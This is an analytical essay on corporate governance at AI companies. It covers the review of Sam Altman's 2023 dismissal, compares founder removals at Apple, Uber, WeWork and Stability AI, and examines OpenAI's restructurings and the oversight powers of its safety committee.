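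OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. It answers several questions about the board and leaves out the most important one about Altman.

| Question | Published answer |
|---|---|
| Did the board have the authority to dismiss him? | Yes, within its broad discretion |
| Was its public post an accurate account of its decision and reasons? | Yes |
| Did concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development cause the decision? | No, a loss of trust did |
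| Did the board investigate fully and hear Altman? | No |
| Did his conduct make removal compulsory? | No |
| Did he mislead the directors, and if so, about what? | No answer |

Altman's critics and supporters can both quote the summary selectively. Critics can point out that WilmerHale found the old board's post accurate, but the firm confirmed only that the directors had honestly stated their reasons, which could still have been mistaken. Supporters can quote the finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but very little conduct forces a board to dismiss a chief executive. Directors can remove a leader simply because they have lost trust, and according to the summary, the old board had that discretion.

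The summary's finding about safety could also lead a reader to conclude wrongly that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune reported. But some of the statements that the directors distrusted concerned safety approvals, and a loss of trust in what a chief executive says about safety tests would fall under "trust" in the summary.

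No written report of the review seems to exist. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained in May 2024 that OpenAI had not explained how the review reached its conclusion and had not shared the report inside or outside the company. Farrow contrasted the oral briefings and 800-word press release with WilmerHale's investigations of the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long.

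There are ordinary reasons not to put a review's findings in writing. Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the review ended, and his lawyers would have asked for any report. Witnesses may speak more openly if they know that nobody will read their words in court. The public also had a stronger claim to the details at Enron and WorldCom, which were listed companies whose investors had lost billions. But OpenAI could still have had a factual report written for directors alone. By choosing not to, it left its board dependent on two people's memory of what the lawyers said.

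Without a report, outsiders also cannot determine whether every director who joined later was briefed. Altman believes they all were, but a person with direct knowledge denies this. OpenAI's 2024 announcement mentions briefings for the special committee, which then advised the full board, but none for directors who joined later.

Altman regained his board seat on 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI announced the outcome of the review. Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board had three members, so this apparently included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo's agreement is some evidence in Altman's favour, since he knew the original complaints, though he may also have concluded that a second attempt to remove Altman would fail. Three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and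 Fidji Simo, joined on the same day. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors.

### Commissioning an inquiry people can believe

The people who commission an inquiry should be able to accept either result. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and no public evidence contradicts him. But they had joined the board through the deal that restored Altman, and a finding against Altman would have reopened the crisis they had just helped to end. It would be better if the departing and arriving directors chose an investigator together, such as a retired judge, before anyone resigned. The departing directors should get the terms in writing while the deal still needs their agreement.

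Those terms should direct the investigator to establish facts. A mandate could read: "For each statement on the attached list, establish what the chief executive said, to whom, what he or she knew at the time, and whether it was accurate. Report separately on the conduct of the board." The accusers could draw up the list, perhaps 15 or 20 items, and the executive could add to it. The directors, not the investigator, should decide whether the executive keeps the job, because the number of misleading statements does not by itself determine whether dismissal is justified.

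Before the first interview, the company should release current and former staff in writing from any agreement that stops them from speaking to the investigator. OpenAI's exit clause was still secret when WilmerHale investigated. Many employees cooperated, but some former employees may have kept quiet for fear of losing their shares, and WilmerHale could not have known how many.

The investigator should also collect documents immediately. Sutskever had sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman as well as the one about Altman. He testified in 2025 that his lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo, and Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received it. An inquiry into the removal of both men would need both memos and the full conversations behind the screenshots.

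Deciding what the chief executive should do in the meantime is harder. Altman ran OpenAI throughout the review, so WilmerHale was interviewing people about a boss who controlled their pay and promotion. Paid leave solves this, but three months without a leader could do serious damage, and leave can make the executive look guilty. If the executive stays, an independent director should have to approve any dismissal, demotion or pay cut affecting a witness, during the inquiry and for a year afterwards.

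The investigator should put the findings in writing, even if the public never sees all of them. The company's lawyers can put their advice about lawsuits in a separate document and the witnesses' names in a sealed annex, which leaves a factual report that directors can read. A court might still order the company to hand over the report, so the investigator should write every sentence with that in mind. The board can publish a shorter version that gives the investigator's conclusion on each alleged statement, including those where there was too little evidence to decide.

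Every director should read the full report before voting on the executive's future, and sign and date a note confirming that they have. Anyone who joins the board later should do the same in their first month. The vote on returning the executive to the board should wait until new directors have had time to read the report and question the investigator. At OpenAI, three new directors joined the board on the same day that Altman regained his seat.

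## Removals that held and founders who came back

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had enough votes to sack the whole board but still lost his job. Votes alone do not decide these contests. Apple, Uber and the AI company Stability AI also parted with well-known founders, and all five cases help show what else matters.

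### Apple in 1985 and 1997

In 1985 Steve Jobs was Apple's chairman and ran its Macintosh division. The chief executive was John Sculley, whom Jobs had helped recruit from PepsiCo two years earlier. Jobs owned about 11% of the shares, more than anyone else, but they carried one vote each and did not give him control of the board.

Macintosh sales were disappointing, and Jobs and Sculley fell out. Walter Isaacson's biography *Steve Jobs* (2011) describes how Sculley made the directors choose between them in April, and they chose Sculley. In May Jobs planned to remove Sculley while he was away in China. A colleague warned Sculley, who cancelled the trip and asked Apple's senior executives, in front of Jobs, whom they supported. They backed Sculley. By the end of the month Jobs had lost his division, and in September he left with five Apple employees to found NeXT, another computer company.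 Apple sued him and settled within months.

Apple's directors had an easier task than OpenAI's. The man they preferred was already running the company, the executives had stated their positions before the decision took effect, and nobody was offering to hire the whole Macintosh team.

Jobs's removal from Apple held for eleven years, but that does not show it was wise. Apple's annual sales grew about eightfold under Sculley, but the board pushed him out in 1993 and the company was soon losing a lot of money. In December 1996 it agreed to buy NeXT for about $400 million, and Jobs came back as an adviser. In July 1997 the directors, led by Edgar Woolard, dismissed the chief executive, Gil Amelio, and asked Jobs to take charge.

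By then Jobs had sold all but one of the Apple shares he received for NeXT, so he had practically no votes. But he could refuse to help, and the directors thought nobody else could save the company. According to Isaacson, Jobs told Woolard he would not come back the next Monday unless the board resigned. Only Woolard and one other director stayed. The new members included Jobs's close friend Larry Ellison, and Jobs became interim chief executive in September.

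A founder who returns to a failing company can demand a new board even if he owns no shares. A board chosen largely by the chief executive will find it hard to refuse him anything. Apple's directors may still have been right to accept this bargain, because the company had just lost about $1 billion in a year, and shareholders did extremely well out of it.

### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, had about 16% of the votes in 2017, according to Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017). Benchmark, a venture capital firm with about 20%, filed the complaint to sue him, so it gives only one side. In June 2016, shareholders including Benchmark had expanded Uber's board from eight seats to eleven and let Kalanick choose who filled the new ones. Benchmark says that he and his allies also controlled the class of stock that elected four other directors. With the chief executive's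 seat, that made eight of the eleven, although the directors in those seats did not always side with him.

This probably explains why Benchmark organised the investors instead of seeking a board vote. Uber was facing complaints of sexual harassment, a lawsuit over trade secrets and a criminal inquiry, and Kalanick had gone on leave. TechCentral reports that the Benchmark partner Bill Gurley spent a weekend collecting investors' signatures. On 20 June two of his colleagues took a letter to Kalanick's hotel in Chicago. They talked for about an hour, and he resigned that night.

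The letter, which appears in full in Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019), came from holders of about 40% of the votes and asked him to resign "immediately and permanently" and give two of his three extra seats to independent directors. They could not outvote everyone else, but they could embarrass him, and *One Bright Spot in the WeWork Debacle* (Florian, 2019) reports that they threatened to publish the letter. Benchmark says it also held back a fraud lawsuit in return for his promises. Another executive might have refused, but Kalanick's mother had died the month before, and he said he did not want Uber "distracted with another fight".

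The investors had no successor ready, and a committee of 14 executives was running Uber. Within 12 hours, more than 1,100 employees, nearly 10% of the staff, had signed a petition for Kalanick's return, according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*. Most other employees had not yet seen it, so his support may have been wider. But the petition included no threat of a walkout, and Kalanick did not get his job back.

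Kalanick kept his hold on the board for longer. He gave up the board seat reserved for the chief executive, as the rules required, but two days after resigning he appointed himself to one of the three other seats he controlled. In his resignation letter he had promised to fill the remaining two with independent directors, and to make this binding by amending the shareholders' voting agreement. When he received the amendment, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

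Benchmark sued Kalanick in August, accusing him of hiding misconduct when he obtained the three board seats and of scheming to return as chief executive. His spokesperson called the suit "riddled with lies and false allegations" (Marinova, 2017, *Read Benchmark's Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It's Suing Former CEO*). Kalanick said he was working hard to find the best successor. His lawyers told the court that Benchmark's $12 million investment had grown to more than $7 billion under him (Fortune, 2017). Some other investors took his side and asked Benchmark to give up its board seat.

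Uber appointed Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive at the end of August, but the fight over the board went on until SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, offered to buy a large stake. In October the directors agreed unanimously to one vote per share, a board of 17, and a two-thirds board vote for any new chief executive, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). They dropped a plan that would also have required a former officer seeking the job to win two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Axios' *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick* (2017) notes that this left Kalanick a way back, though a much harder one. The Drive's *Judge Dismisses Benchmark's Lawsuit Against Ex-Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* reports that the changes took effect on 18 January 2018 and that Benchmark moved to drop its suit the same day. The settlement had taken seven months, although Kalanick's resignation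 took only a day. No court ruled on whether Benchmark's accusations were true.

### WeWork in 2019

When WeWork filed to go public in August 2019, Neumann's shares carried 20 votes each. According to Fortune (2019), he could have removed every director by himself. Investors objected to his voting power, to his business dealings with the company, and to a plan that gave his wife a say in choosing his successor if he died. SoftBank had invested in January at a $47 billion valuation, but by mid-September bankers thought WeWork might list at as little as $15 billion, Fortune (2019) reported. Neumann cut his shares to 10 votes each, but he still had control and investors were not satisfied.

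WeWork was losing money and needed either a successful listing or more cash from SoftBank, its largest backer. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, led the effort to remove Neumann. On 24 September the board voted him out as chief executive, and Neumann voted against himself, according to three people familiar with the vote cited in *WeWork's Neumann voted to oust himself as CEO after failed IPO* (Franklin, Sen and Koh, 2019). He agreed to reduce his shares to three votes each and gave up his voting majority, but stayed on as chairman. Two senior colleagues took over the same day (The Register, 2019).

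According to Florian, Neumann left because the directors persuaded him that it was in his own financial interest. He had the votes to stay, but his shares would have been worth very little if the company had gone bankrupt.

In October SoftBank agreed to rescue WeWork. *‘You’ve Got to Be Kidding Me’* (Huet and Tan, 2019) reported that Neumann could get up to $1.2 billion from share sales and a fee, plus a $500 million credit line. In return he gave up the chairmanship and let the board vote his shares. The company was preparing to lay off thousands of people and could not afford their severance. One employee wrote, "So we're too broke to pay employees severance, but Adam gets $200m?"

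SoftBank's offer to buy up to $3 billion of shares was also open to other shareholders. Owners of more than 90% of the eligible shares accepted, but SoftBank cancelled the offer in April 2020, saying that some of its conditions remained unmet. Neumann and a committee of WeWork directors sued, then settled with SoftBank in February 2021 on confidential terms. BusinessLIVE's *Adam Neumann back to being a billionaire after WeWork’s metamorphosis* (2021) describes a later company filing that disclosed $185 million for Neumann's promise not to compete, $106 million as a settlement payment and $578 million for some of his shares. SoftBank also extended a $432 million loan to him. Since the $578 million bought shares, his departure itself cost closer to $291 million.

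The rescue also gave SoftBank and its Vision Fund the right to name five of WeWork's ten directors, according to *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020), a court opinion that takes most of its facts from Neumann's complaint. By the end of 2019 the board controlled Neumann's votes, but SoftBank and the fund owned more than half the equity and had replaced him as the dominant shareholder.

### Stability AI in 2024

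Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and was its chief executive. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Coatue, one of Stability's main investors, had asked him to resign and was worried about the company's finances. In March 2024, days after reports that several of Stable Diffusion's creators had left, he resigned as chief executive and director. Two executives took over as interim co-chief executives.

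Mostaque said he held the controlling shares and the decision to leave was his own. He wanted to work on decentralised AI, and argued that the concentration of power in AI was bad for everyone. Pressure from investors and a shortage of money may also have influenced him, but no public record shows that anyone forced him out. In June the company raised money from new investors and appointed a permanent chief executive.

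The case shows that researchers who leave an AI company one at a time, without a petition or a rival's offer to hire them all, can weaken a founder whom nobody can outvote. It is a poor guide to removing an unwilling leader.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Leader's formal votes | Who moved first, and their leverage | Staff reaction | Time taken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
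| Apple 1985 (Jobs) | About 11% | Sculley, with the board's support | Executives backed Sculley; five people left with Jobs | Seven weeks to remove his duties | Lost staff and a short lawsuit |
| Apple 1997 (Jobs returns) | One share | Directors; Jobs could refuse to help them | No organised opposition | About ten weeks from Amelio's dismissal | All but two directors left |
| Uber 2017 (Kalanick) | About 16%, and the right to fill three board seats | Investors with 40% of the votes; threats of publicity and a lawsuit | Nearly 10% asked for his return | One day, then seven months | A lawsuit and ten weeks without a chief executive |
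| WeWork 2019 (Neumann) | A majority | SoftBank, which could supply the cash | Anger at his exit terms | Six weeks from the public filing | About $291 million, besides share purchases and a loan |
| OpenAI 2023 (Altman) | One of six board votes | Four directors, with legal power only | More than 90% threatened to leave | Reversed in five days | Three of the four directors lost their seats |
| Stability AI 2024 (Mostaque) | Control, by his own account | Coatue asked him to go; money was short | Key researchers had already left | About five months | Lost staff and a rescue by new investors |

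A leader's voting power is a poor guide to whether he wins. Neumann had the most votes and lost, while Jobs in 1997 and Altman in 2023 won with almost none. The people who could supply money and labour mattered more. SoftBank wanted Neumann gone, and WeWork could not operate without its money. Microsoft offered Altman a laboratory and offered his staff jobs.

A removal also seems more likely to hold when a successor is ready to take over and accepts the decision, as at Apple in 1985 and at WeWork. Uber had no successor ready, and Benchmark complained that Kalanick was using the gap to plan his return. OpenAI's board had an interim chief executive who wanted Sam Altman reinstated.

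Six episodes, famous because they were dramatic, cannot prove a rule, and comparing any six cases on enough points will turn up something that seems to explain them. How well each company was doing may by itself explain much of the pattern. Macintosh sales were weak in 1985, Uber was in disgrace, and WeWork and Stability AI were short of money, whereas OpenAI was growing faster than almost any company in history. Staff and investors have more reason to defend a leader who is making them rich, so the directors of a thriving AI company should expect a contest more like OpenAI's than WeWork's.

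### Why boards so rarely dismiss anyone

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, used a far larger sample and found that about 2% of the chief executives of America's largest companies were fired each year between 1970 and 2006. At that rate, a director who serves for nine years has roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing even one dismissal (1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%), so most boards that dismiss a chief executive will be doing it for the first time.

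Taylor built a model of a board that gradually learns how good its chief executive is and weighs the gain from a replacement against the cost. He estimated that dismissals would be as rare as they are only if the cost to the average board were at least $200 million. He attributes most of that cost to entrenchment, meaning losses that directors feel and shareholders do not, such as losing a friend or risking their seats. Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss about 13% of chief executives a year.

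Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine that interviewed Taylor, gives a much larger total of $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is a real cost to the company, such as severance and disruption, and $1 billion is entrenchment. The two totals are too far apart to quote either as the price of a dismissal, but in both, most of the cost is the directors' reluctance to dismiss.

Taylor inferred that reluctance from how few dismissals there were, so a board with a good reason to keep its executive that the model leaves out would also look entrenched. He found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of companies in the S&P 500 share index. Shareholders may also accept a friendly board to attract a talented executive.

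Directors who remove a chief executive do take a personal risk, though. The board of the computer maker HP forced out Mark Hurd for what Bloxham (2011), in *Should more CEOs be fired?*, calls ethics violations. She reports that his successor, with help from the new chair, then asked for directors to volunteer their resignations. Before a board considers a dismissal, it should make sure that the company's insurance and its promise to pay directors' legal costs would stay in force under a new leader.

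### A removal plan

A board should draft this plan in ordinary times, as part of a yearly review of who could succeed the chief executive. Some of the steps guard against problems seen in only one case, so directors should treat them as sensible precautions, not a tested formula.

1. Find a successor who agrees with the decision. The successor should promise in writing to serve for at least six months and to defend the dismissal to staff. If the yearly review always includes private talks with two or three possible successors, one more conversation will not give the board away.

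2. Sound out investors and key staff lawfully. Each year, ask the main funders and suppliers what they would need to hear if the chief executive left suddenly. Just before acting, the board's lawyer can clear a handful of people to know, after they agree in writing to keep the secret. If the company is listed, they must not trade its shares until the news is public. Every addition to the list has a price: if each person has a 3% chance of leaking, ten people bring the risk to 26% and thirty to 60%. Directors should also ask what a funder wants in return, since SoftBank's help came with half of WeWork's board.

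3. Settle the leader's votes, board seats and severance in the same document as the resignation, and have everyone sign at once. Benchmark accepted Kalanick's promise to sign an amendment later and spent months trying to enforce it. If the leader won't sign, the board must be able to act by its own vote, and it should know in advance whether the leader could then replace the directors.

4. Write a truthful explanation of about a page. It should give two or three facts that the directors can document, and include the executive's reply. For example: "On 4 May the chief executive told us that the model had passed its safety review. The review was not finished. He says he misread the report. We have found three similar cases since January and no longer rely on what he tells us." A lawyer should check every sentence, and the successor should be willing to read it aloud.

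5. Protect staff pay before the announcement. The board can confirm that salaries and the vesting of shares will continue, and set aside retention payments for people it could not quickly replace. If employees are about to sell shares, directors should ask the buyers whether they will go ahead under a new leader. They cannot guarantee it, as WeWork's shareholders learned. Staff will also compare the leader's severance with their own, so the board should fix both together.

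6. Arrange access and communications to the hour. Copy the relevant records first. When the announcement goes out, change who can approve payments, write to all staff and reach the systems that hold the company's AI models. One director and the successor should meet employees within an hour or two and take questions. The departing leader should keep personal messages and contacts, because petty treatment wins sympathy.

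7. Decide beforehand what would justify a reversal, and have every director sign it. Proof that a central accusation was false should be enough. A petition should not be, because signing costs little when everyone else is doing it. Suppose the board has listed 30 people whom the company can't do without. If 15 of them hand in their notice, the directors should meet that day and first consider a different successor.

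After the last step, a board may decide not to go ahead. If the directors know they would give in to a threatened walkout, they should try something they can sustain, such as appointing an independent chair or giving someone else control of deals with the leader's other companies.

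## Making safeguards hard to undo

OpenAI's directors lost to Sam Altman in November 2023 even though nobody had changed the organisation's rules. A leader can also escape oversight by changing the rules, which takes longer but attracts less attention because each change usually comes with a commercial reason and the board's approval.

### How a leader can change the structure

A promise in one company's charter binds only that company. If a leader moves the staff, contracts and technology into a new subsidiary, the old charter can stay unchanged while governing less and less. A leader can also get the charter amended, or arrange a merger that replaces it. Reincorporating in another state changes the law that directors answer to. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that Musk moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled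 his Tesla pay award.

Most of these moves need the consent of directors, who may be easier to replace than to persuade. Investors can add pressure by making their funding conditional on the change, so that a director who votes no seems to be voting to bankrupt the company. The condition may be the investors' idea, but the chief executive usually negotiates it and may welcome it, so directors should ask who first suggested it.

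Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI created new entities, replaced most of its board and accepted funding that came with conditions. The public record does not show that anyone planned this sequence, and the company needed the money.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

According to *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI said it had received only about $130 million of the $1 billion originally pledged. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit, and employees moved there and received equity. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

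The nonprofit's board kept all its formal powers, but staff and investors now stood to gain if the remaining limits on profit were removed. In 2023, many of them helped defeat the board.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was loose from the start. According to the chapter, a 100-fold cap on Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have let it receive $1.3 trillion, although OpenAI had said it expected to set lower caps for later investors. A rule change then let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would reach about 250-fold after five years and 620-fold after ten, so it could have become meaningless without anyone abolishing it.

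### Karnofsky's disputed vote

Holden Karnofsky's disputed vote was on this structure, which he thought severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the New Yorker, which thezvi quotes. The magazine reported that a lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further". Notes from the time record him voting against the structure, but the minutes record an abstention, which the magazine called a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI replied that employees recall him abstaining, and provided the minutes.

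The lawyer and whoever took the notes are the people to ask, and earlier drafts of the minutes would show whether anyone changed the entry. The minutes themselves can't settle the question because they are in dispute. Nor can Karnofsky's quoted words, since a director could say them before voting no or abstaining. His family tie to Anthropic is a reason for caution about anything he says today, but Anthropic did not exist then, so rivalry between the companies can't have influenced notes made at the time.

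One dissenting vote would not have stopped the plan. OpenAI's tax filing for the end of 2018 listed seven directors, and its March 2019 announcement gave a somewhat different list, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Karnofsky was on both. But a recorded dissent might have led the officials who supervise charities to ask how the board had valued the nonprofit's interest. They examined that question closely only when OpenAI restructured again.

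### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a "significant" stake. Under this plan the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024.

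In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. By then, according to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had helped dismiss Altman, so most of the people deciding whether to give up the 2019 structure had never had to defend it.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings says her office and California's attorney general prompted the change. As an elected official, she has an incentive to claim credit, but no public record shows OpenAI's directors resisting the original plan themselves. The board unanimously approved the final terms, which took effect that October.

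| | From 2019 | Proposed in December 2024 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit chooses the company's directors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mission comes before profit | On every decision | Directors would balance the two | On safety and security decisions |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes, rising from 2025 | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | A "significant" stake | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

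The change in the second row drew the least attention. The old commercial company's operating agreement had put the charitable mission above everything else, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employees, pointed out during the negotiations. The new company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security matters.

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how large OpenAI becomes. As an invented example, suppose the old caps had let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, compared with $260 billion under the new ones. It would receive the same amount under either if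 OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion. This example leaves out the nonprofit's warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years (about 17% a year).

The nonprofit therefore gave up most of what it would have gained if OpenAI succeeded enormously, in return for a share of the gains from a more ordinary success. Bret Taylor (2025) defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that it gives the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. An investor group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI that February, so the nonprofit got a holding worth more than the offer and kept control. Delaware also hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal.

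Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won. It calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but says it is still contrary to the charity's mission.

### What the attorneys general secured

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts only while it holds them. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither it nor Delaware's announcement uses that word for the power to remove them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the Foundation's control over who sits on the board "almost complete". Anyone relying on that control should check the company's charter to see whether anyone else can remove a director.

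The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new shares that would vote on directors. It also can't use a merger to avoid the Class N rights. The Foundation's 26% stake consists of ordinary shares, so it could sell the stake without losing control.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and has what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the company's actions on these questions. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The attorney general must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

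The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Both states also required that, within a year, a second person serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI first said that an existing director would give up a company seat, but the OpenAI Foundation instead brought in a newcomer, Christiano. This satisfies Delaware's wording, but California's refers to a "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone already on the board in October 2025. Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a new one did.

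The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. If all 11 directors attend and an ordinary majority is enough, six votes would pass that decision. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, and they could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano, if both objected.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the Class N rights. The memorandum does not mention handing the shares back, although that would probably count as a change of control. Twenty-one days is short, given that Delaware's review of the recapitalisation took more than a year. The period begins only once the notice contains all the material facts, which gives the attorney general some room to ask for more information.

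OpenAI's planned stock market listing could test these terms. The company filed confidentially in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The commentary on Class N, published the following month, urged the securities regulator to pause the listing until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. If Class N lowered the company's value by even 5%, bankers could tell the directors that giving up Class N would be worth about $43 billion.

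### What remains with the chief executive

None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs mentions the chief executive, and Altman or his delegate still makes the first decision on each release. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The safety committee can overrule the decision, but most of its information comes from people who work for Altman. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) still described it as "supposedly" having an effective approval right.

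Management also has the first say on what counts as a safety question, because the company's articles do not define the term and whoever writes the board paper will usually choose the label. For example, if OpenAI wants to launch a chatbot for teenagers, the directors must ignore the profit if the launch is labelled a safety decision, but may weigh it against other things if it is labelled a product decision.

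Altman sits on both boards, so he is one of the 11 people who choose the directors overseeing him. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to him. That is a journalist's judgement, and OpenAI did turn down his proposed investment in Helion. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on keeping their duties separate, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

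OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". The concern is reasonable, since the 2023 board badly misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react, and the Harvard chapter suggests this was partly because the board was distant from the business. But Kolter hears everything the company's board hears without being a member of it, and three or four more Foundation directors could do the same.

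### How each design fails

| Design | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | Shareholders who want the mission dropped | The same people fill both boards, or the parent depends on the company for money and information |
| Public benefit corporation | Lawsuits over putting the mission ahead of profit | Directors may also put profit ahead of the mission |
| Purpose trust | Investors choosing the whole board | Trustees do too little and nobody has a reason to sue them |
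| Supervoting shares with no end date | Takeovers and impatient investors | The founder's judgement or commitment fades and nobody can act |
| Supervoting shares with an end date | The same, for a fixed period | The founder changes the rules before the date, or investors take over after it |
| Staggered board | Sudden replacement of the directors | It protects captured directors too, and directors can still resign under pressure |

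Foundation-owned companies are common in parts of Europe, and the Harvard chapter reports that researchers have found them fairly profitable. These companies seem to keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers but still think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's directors may well feel like owners, but they are only weakly separated from its managers.

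A purpose trust exists to serve a goal, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue careless trustees. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and some large groups of stockholders can sue its trustees. But according to the chapter, stockholders might sue trustees who harm the business but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allow something profitable and unsafe.

A staggered board delays challengers who want to replace a majority of directors. Delaware allows up to three groups of directors, with one group facing election each year, so a seven-seat board would normally have groups of two, two and three. A majority is four. Challengers who win every available seat would hold at most three after the first election and at least four after the second (2 + 2 or 2 + 3). Replacing a majority therefore takes two annual elections, which means a little over a year if the challengers start just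 before an annual meeting and nearly two if they start just after one.

When directors serve staggered terms, those in office can hold off challengers for longer if they are allowed to enlarge the board. Suppose challengers win two of seven seats in the first election. The other five directors then add two seats, fill them with allies and place both in the group that comes up for election last. A majority is now five of nine, and the second election brings the challengers only to four, so they need a third election. A charter with staggered terms should therefore also fix the size of the board.

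The same delay can work against a founder who controls most of the votes. If the directors dismissed him, staggered terms would keep him from electing a friendly majority until the second annual meeting, unless he could enlarge the board himself. But staggered terms would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, because they agreed to resign rather than being voted out.

### Founder control and the mission

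Founders often say they need extra votes to protect the mission from investors. The economists Hart and Zingales explain how investors can destroy a mission that most of them support. Suppose a bidder offers 20% above the market price for a company and plans to scrap its safety work. A shareholder with a tiny holding may hate the plan, but her decision almost certainly won't change the outcome, so refusing would just mean giving up the profit. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins. A board that fears such a takeover may therefore cut the safety work itself. Hart and Zingales include shares with extra votes among the defences a founder could set up in advance.

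Supporters add that founder control lets leaders plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports. Whitehead, who is wary of founder control, concedes that most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had formally met good governance standards.

One objection to giving founders extra votes is that the votes protect whatever the founder wants, even if the founder no longer believes in the mission. The Harvard chapter asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safety, and concludes that there may be no easy answer. Extra votes also don't protect against staff and suppliers, whom the chapter considers a bigger threat to a private AI company than its shareholders. This second objection is weaker now that Anthropic has listed and OpenAI is preparing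 to, because anyone can buy shares in a listed company.

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that the problem with giving founders extra votes grows with time. A founder's special skills matter most in the early years, while the harm from being unable to replace the founder tends to rise. A founder who owns little of the company has little reason to give up control when it starts to do harm. If the founder's continued control costs shareholders $10 billion, a founder with 2% of the shares loses $200 million and keeps the job, whereas one with 20% would lose $2 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

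Both sides have a good argument, but they are partly talking about different powers. Ordinary supervoting shares let a founder block a takeover, which protects the mission from investors. They also let the founder choose the directors who could dismiss the chief executive, which protects the founder. According to UA.News, Anthropic's prospectus warns that its founders' votes could hinder both an unwanted merger and an attempt to remove directors.

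A charter can give founders a veto over selling the company or changing its mission, while a body with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. Investors could then not buy the company and drop its mission without the founders' consent, and founders could not choose most of the directors who oversee them. Anthropic's structure is fairly close to this, except that its founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust that elects the board's majority.

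Directors whom nobody can outvote may be foolish, or may slowly come to share the investors' views, as a founder might point out. If that happens, the body that appointed them can replace them. Nobody can replace a founder with a permanent majority, so founder control completes a capture when it also covers the people who the company promised would check the founder.

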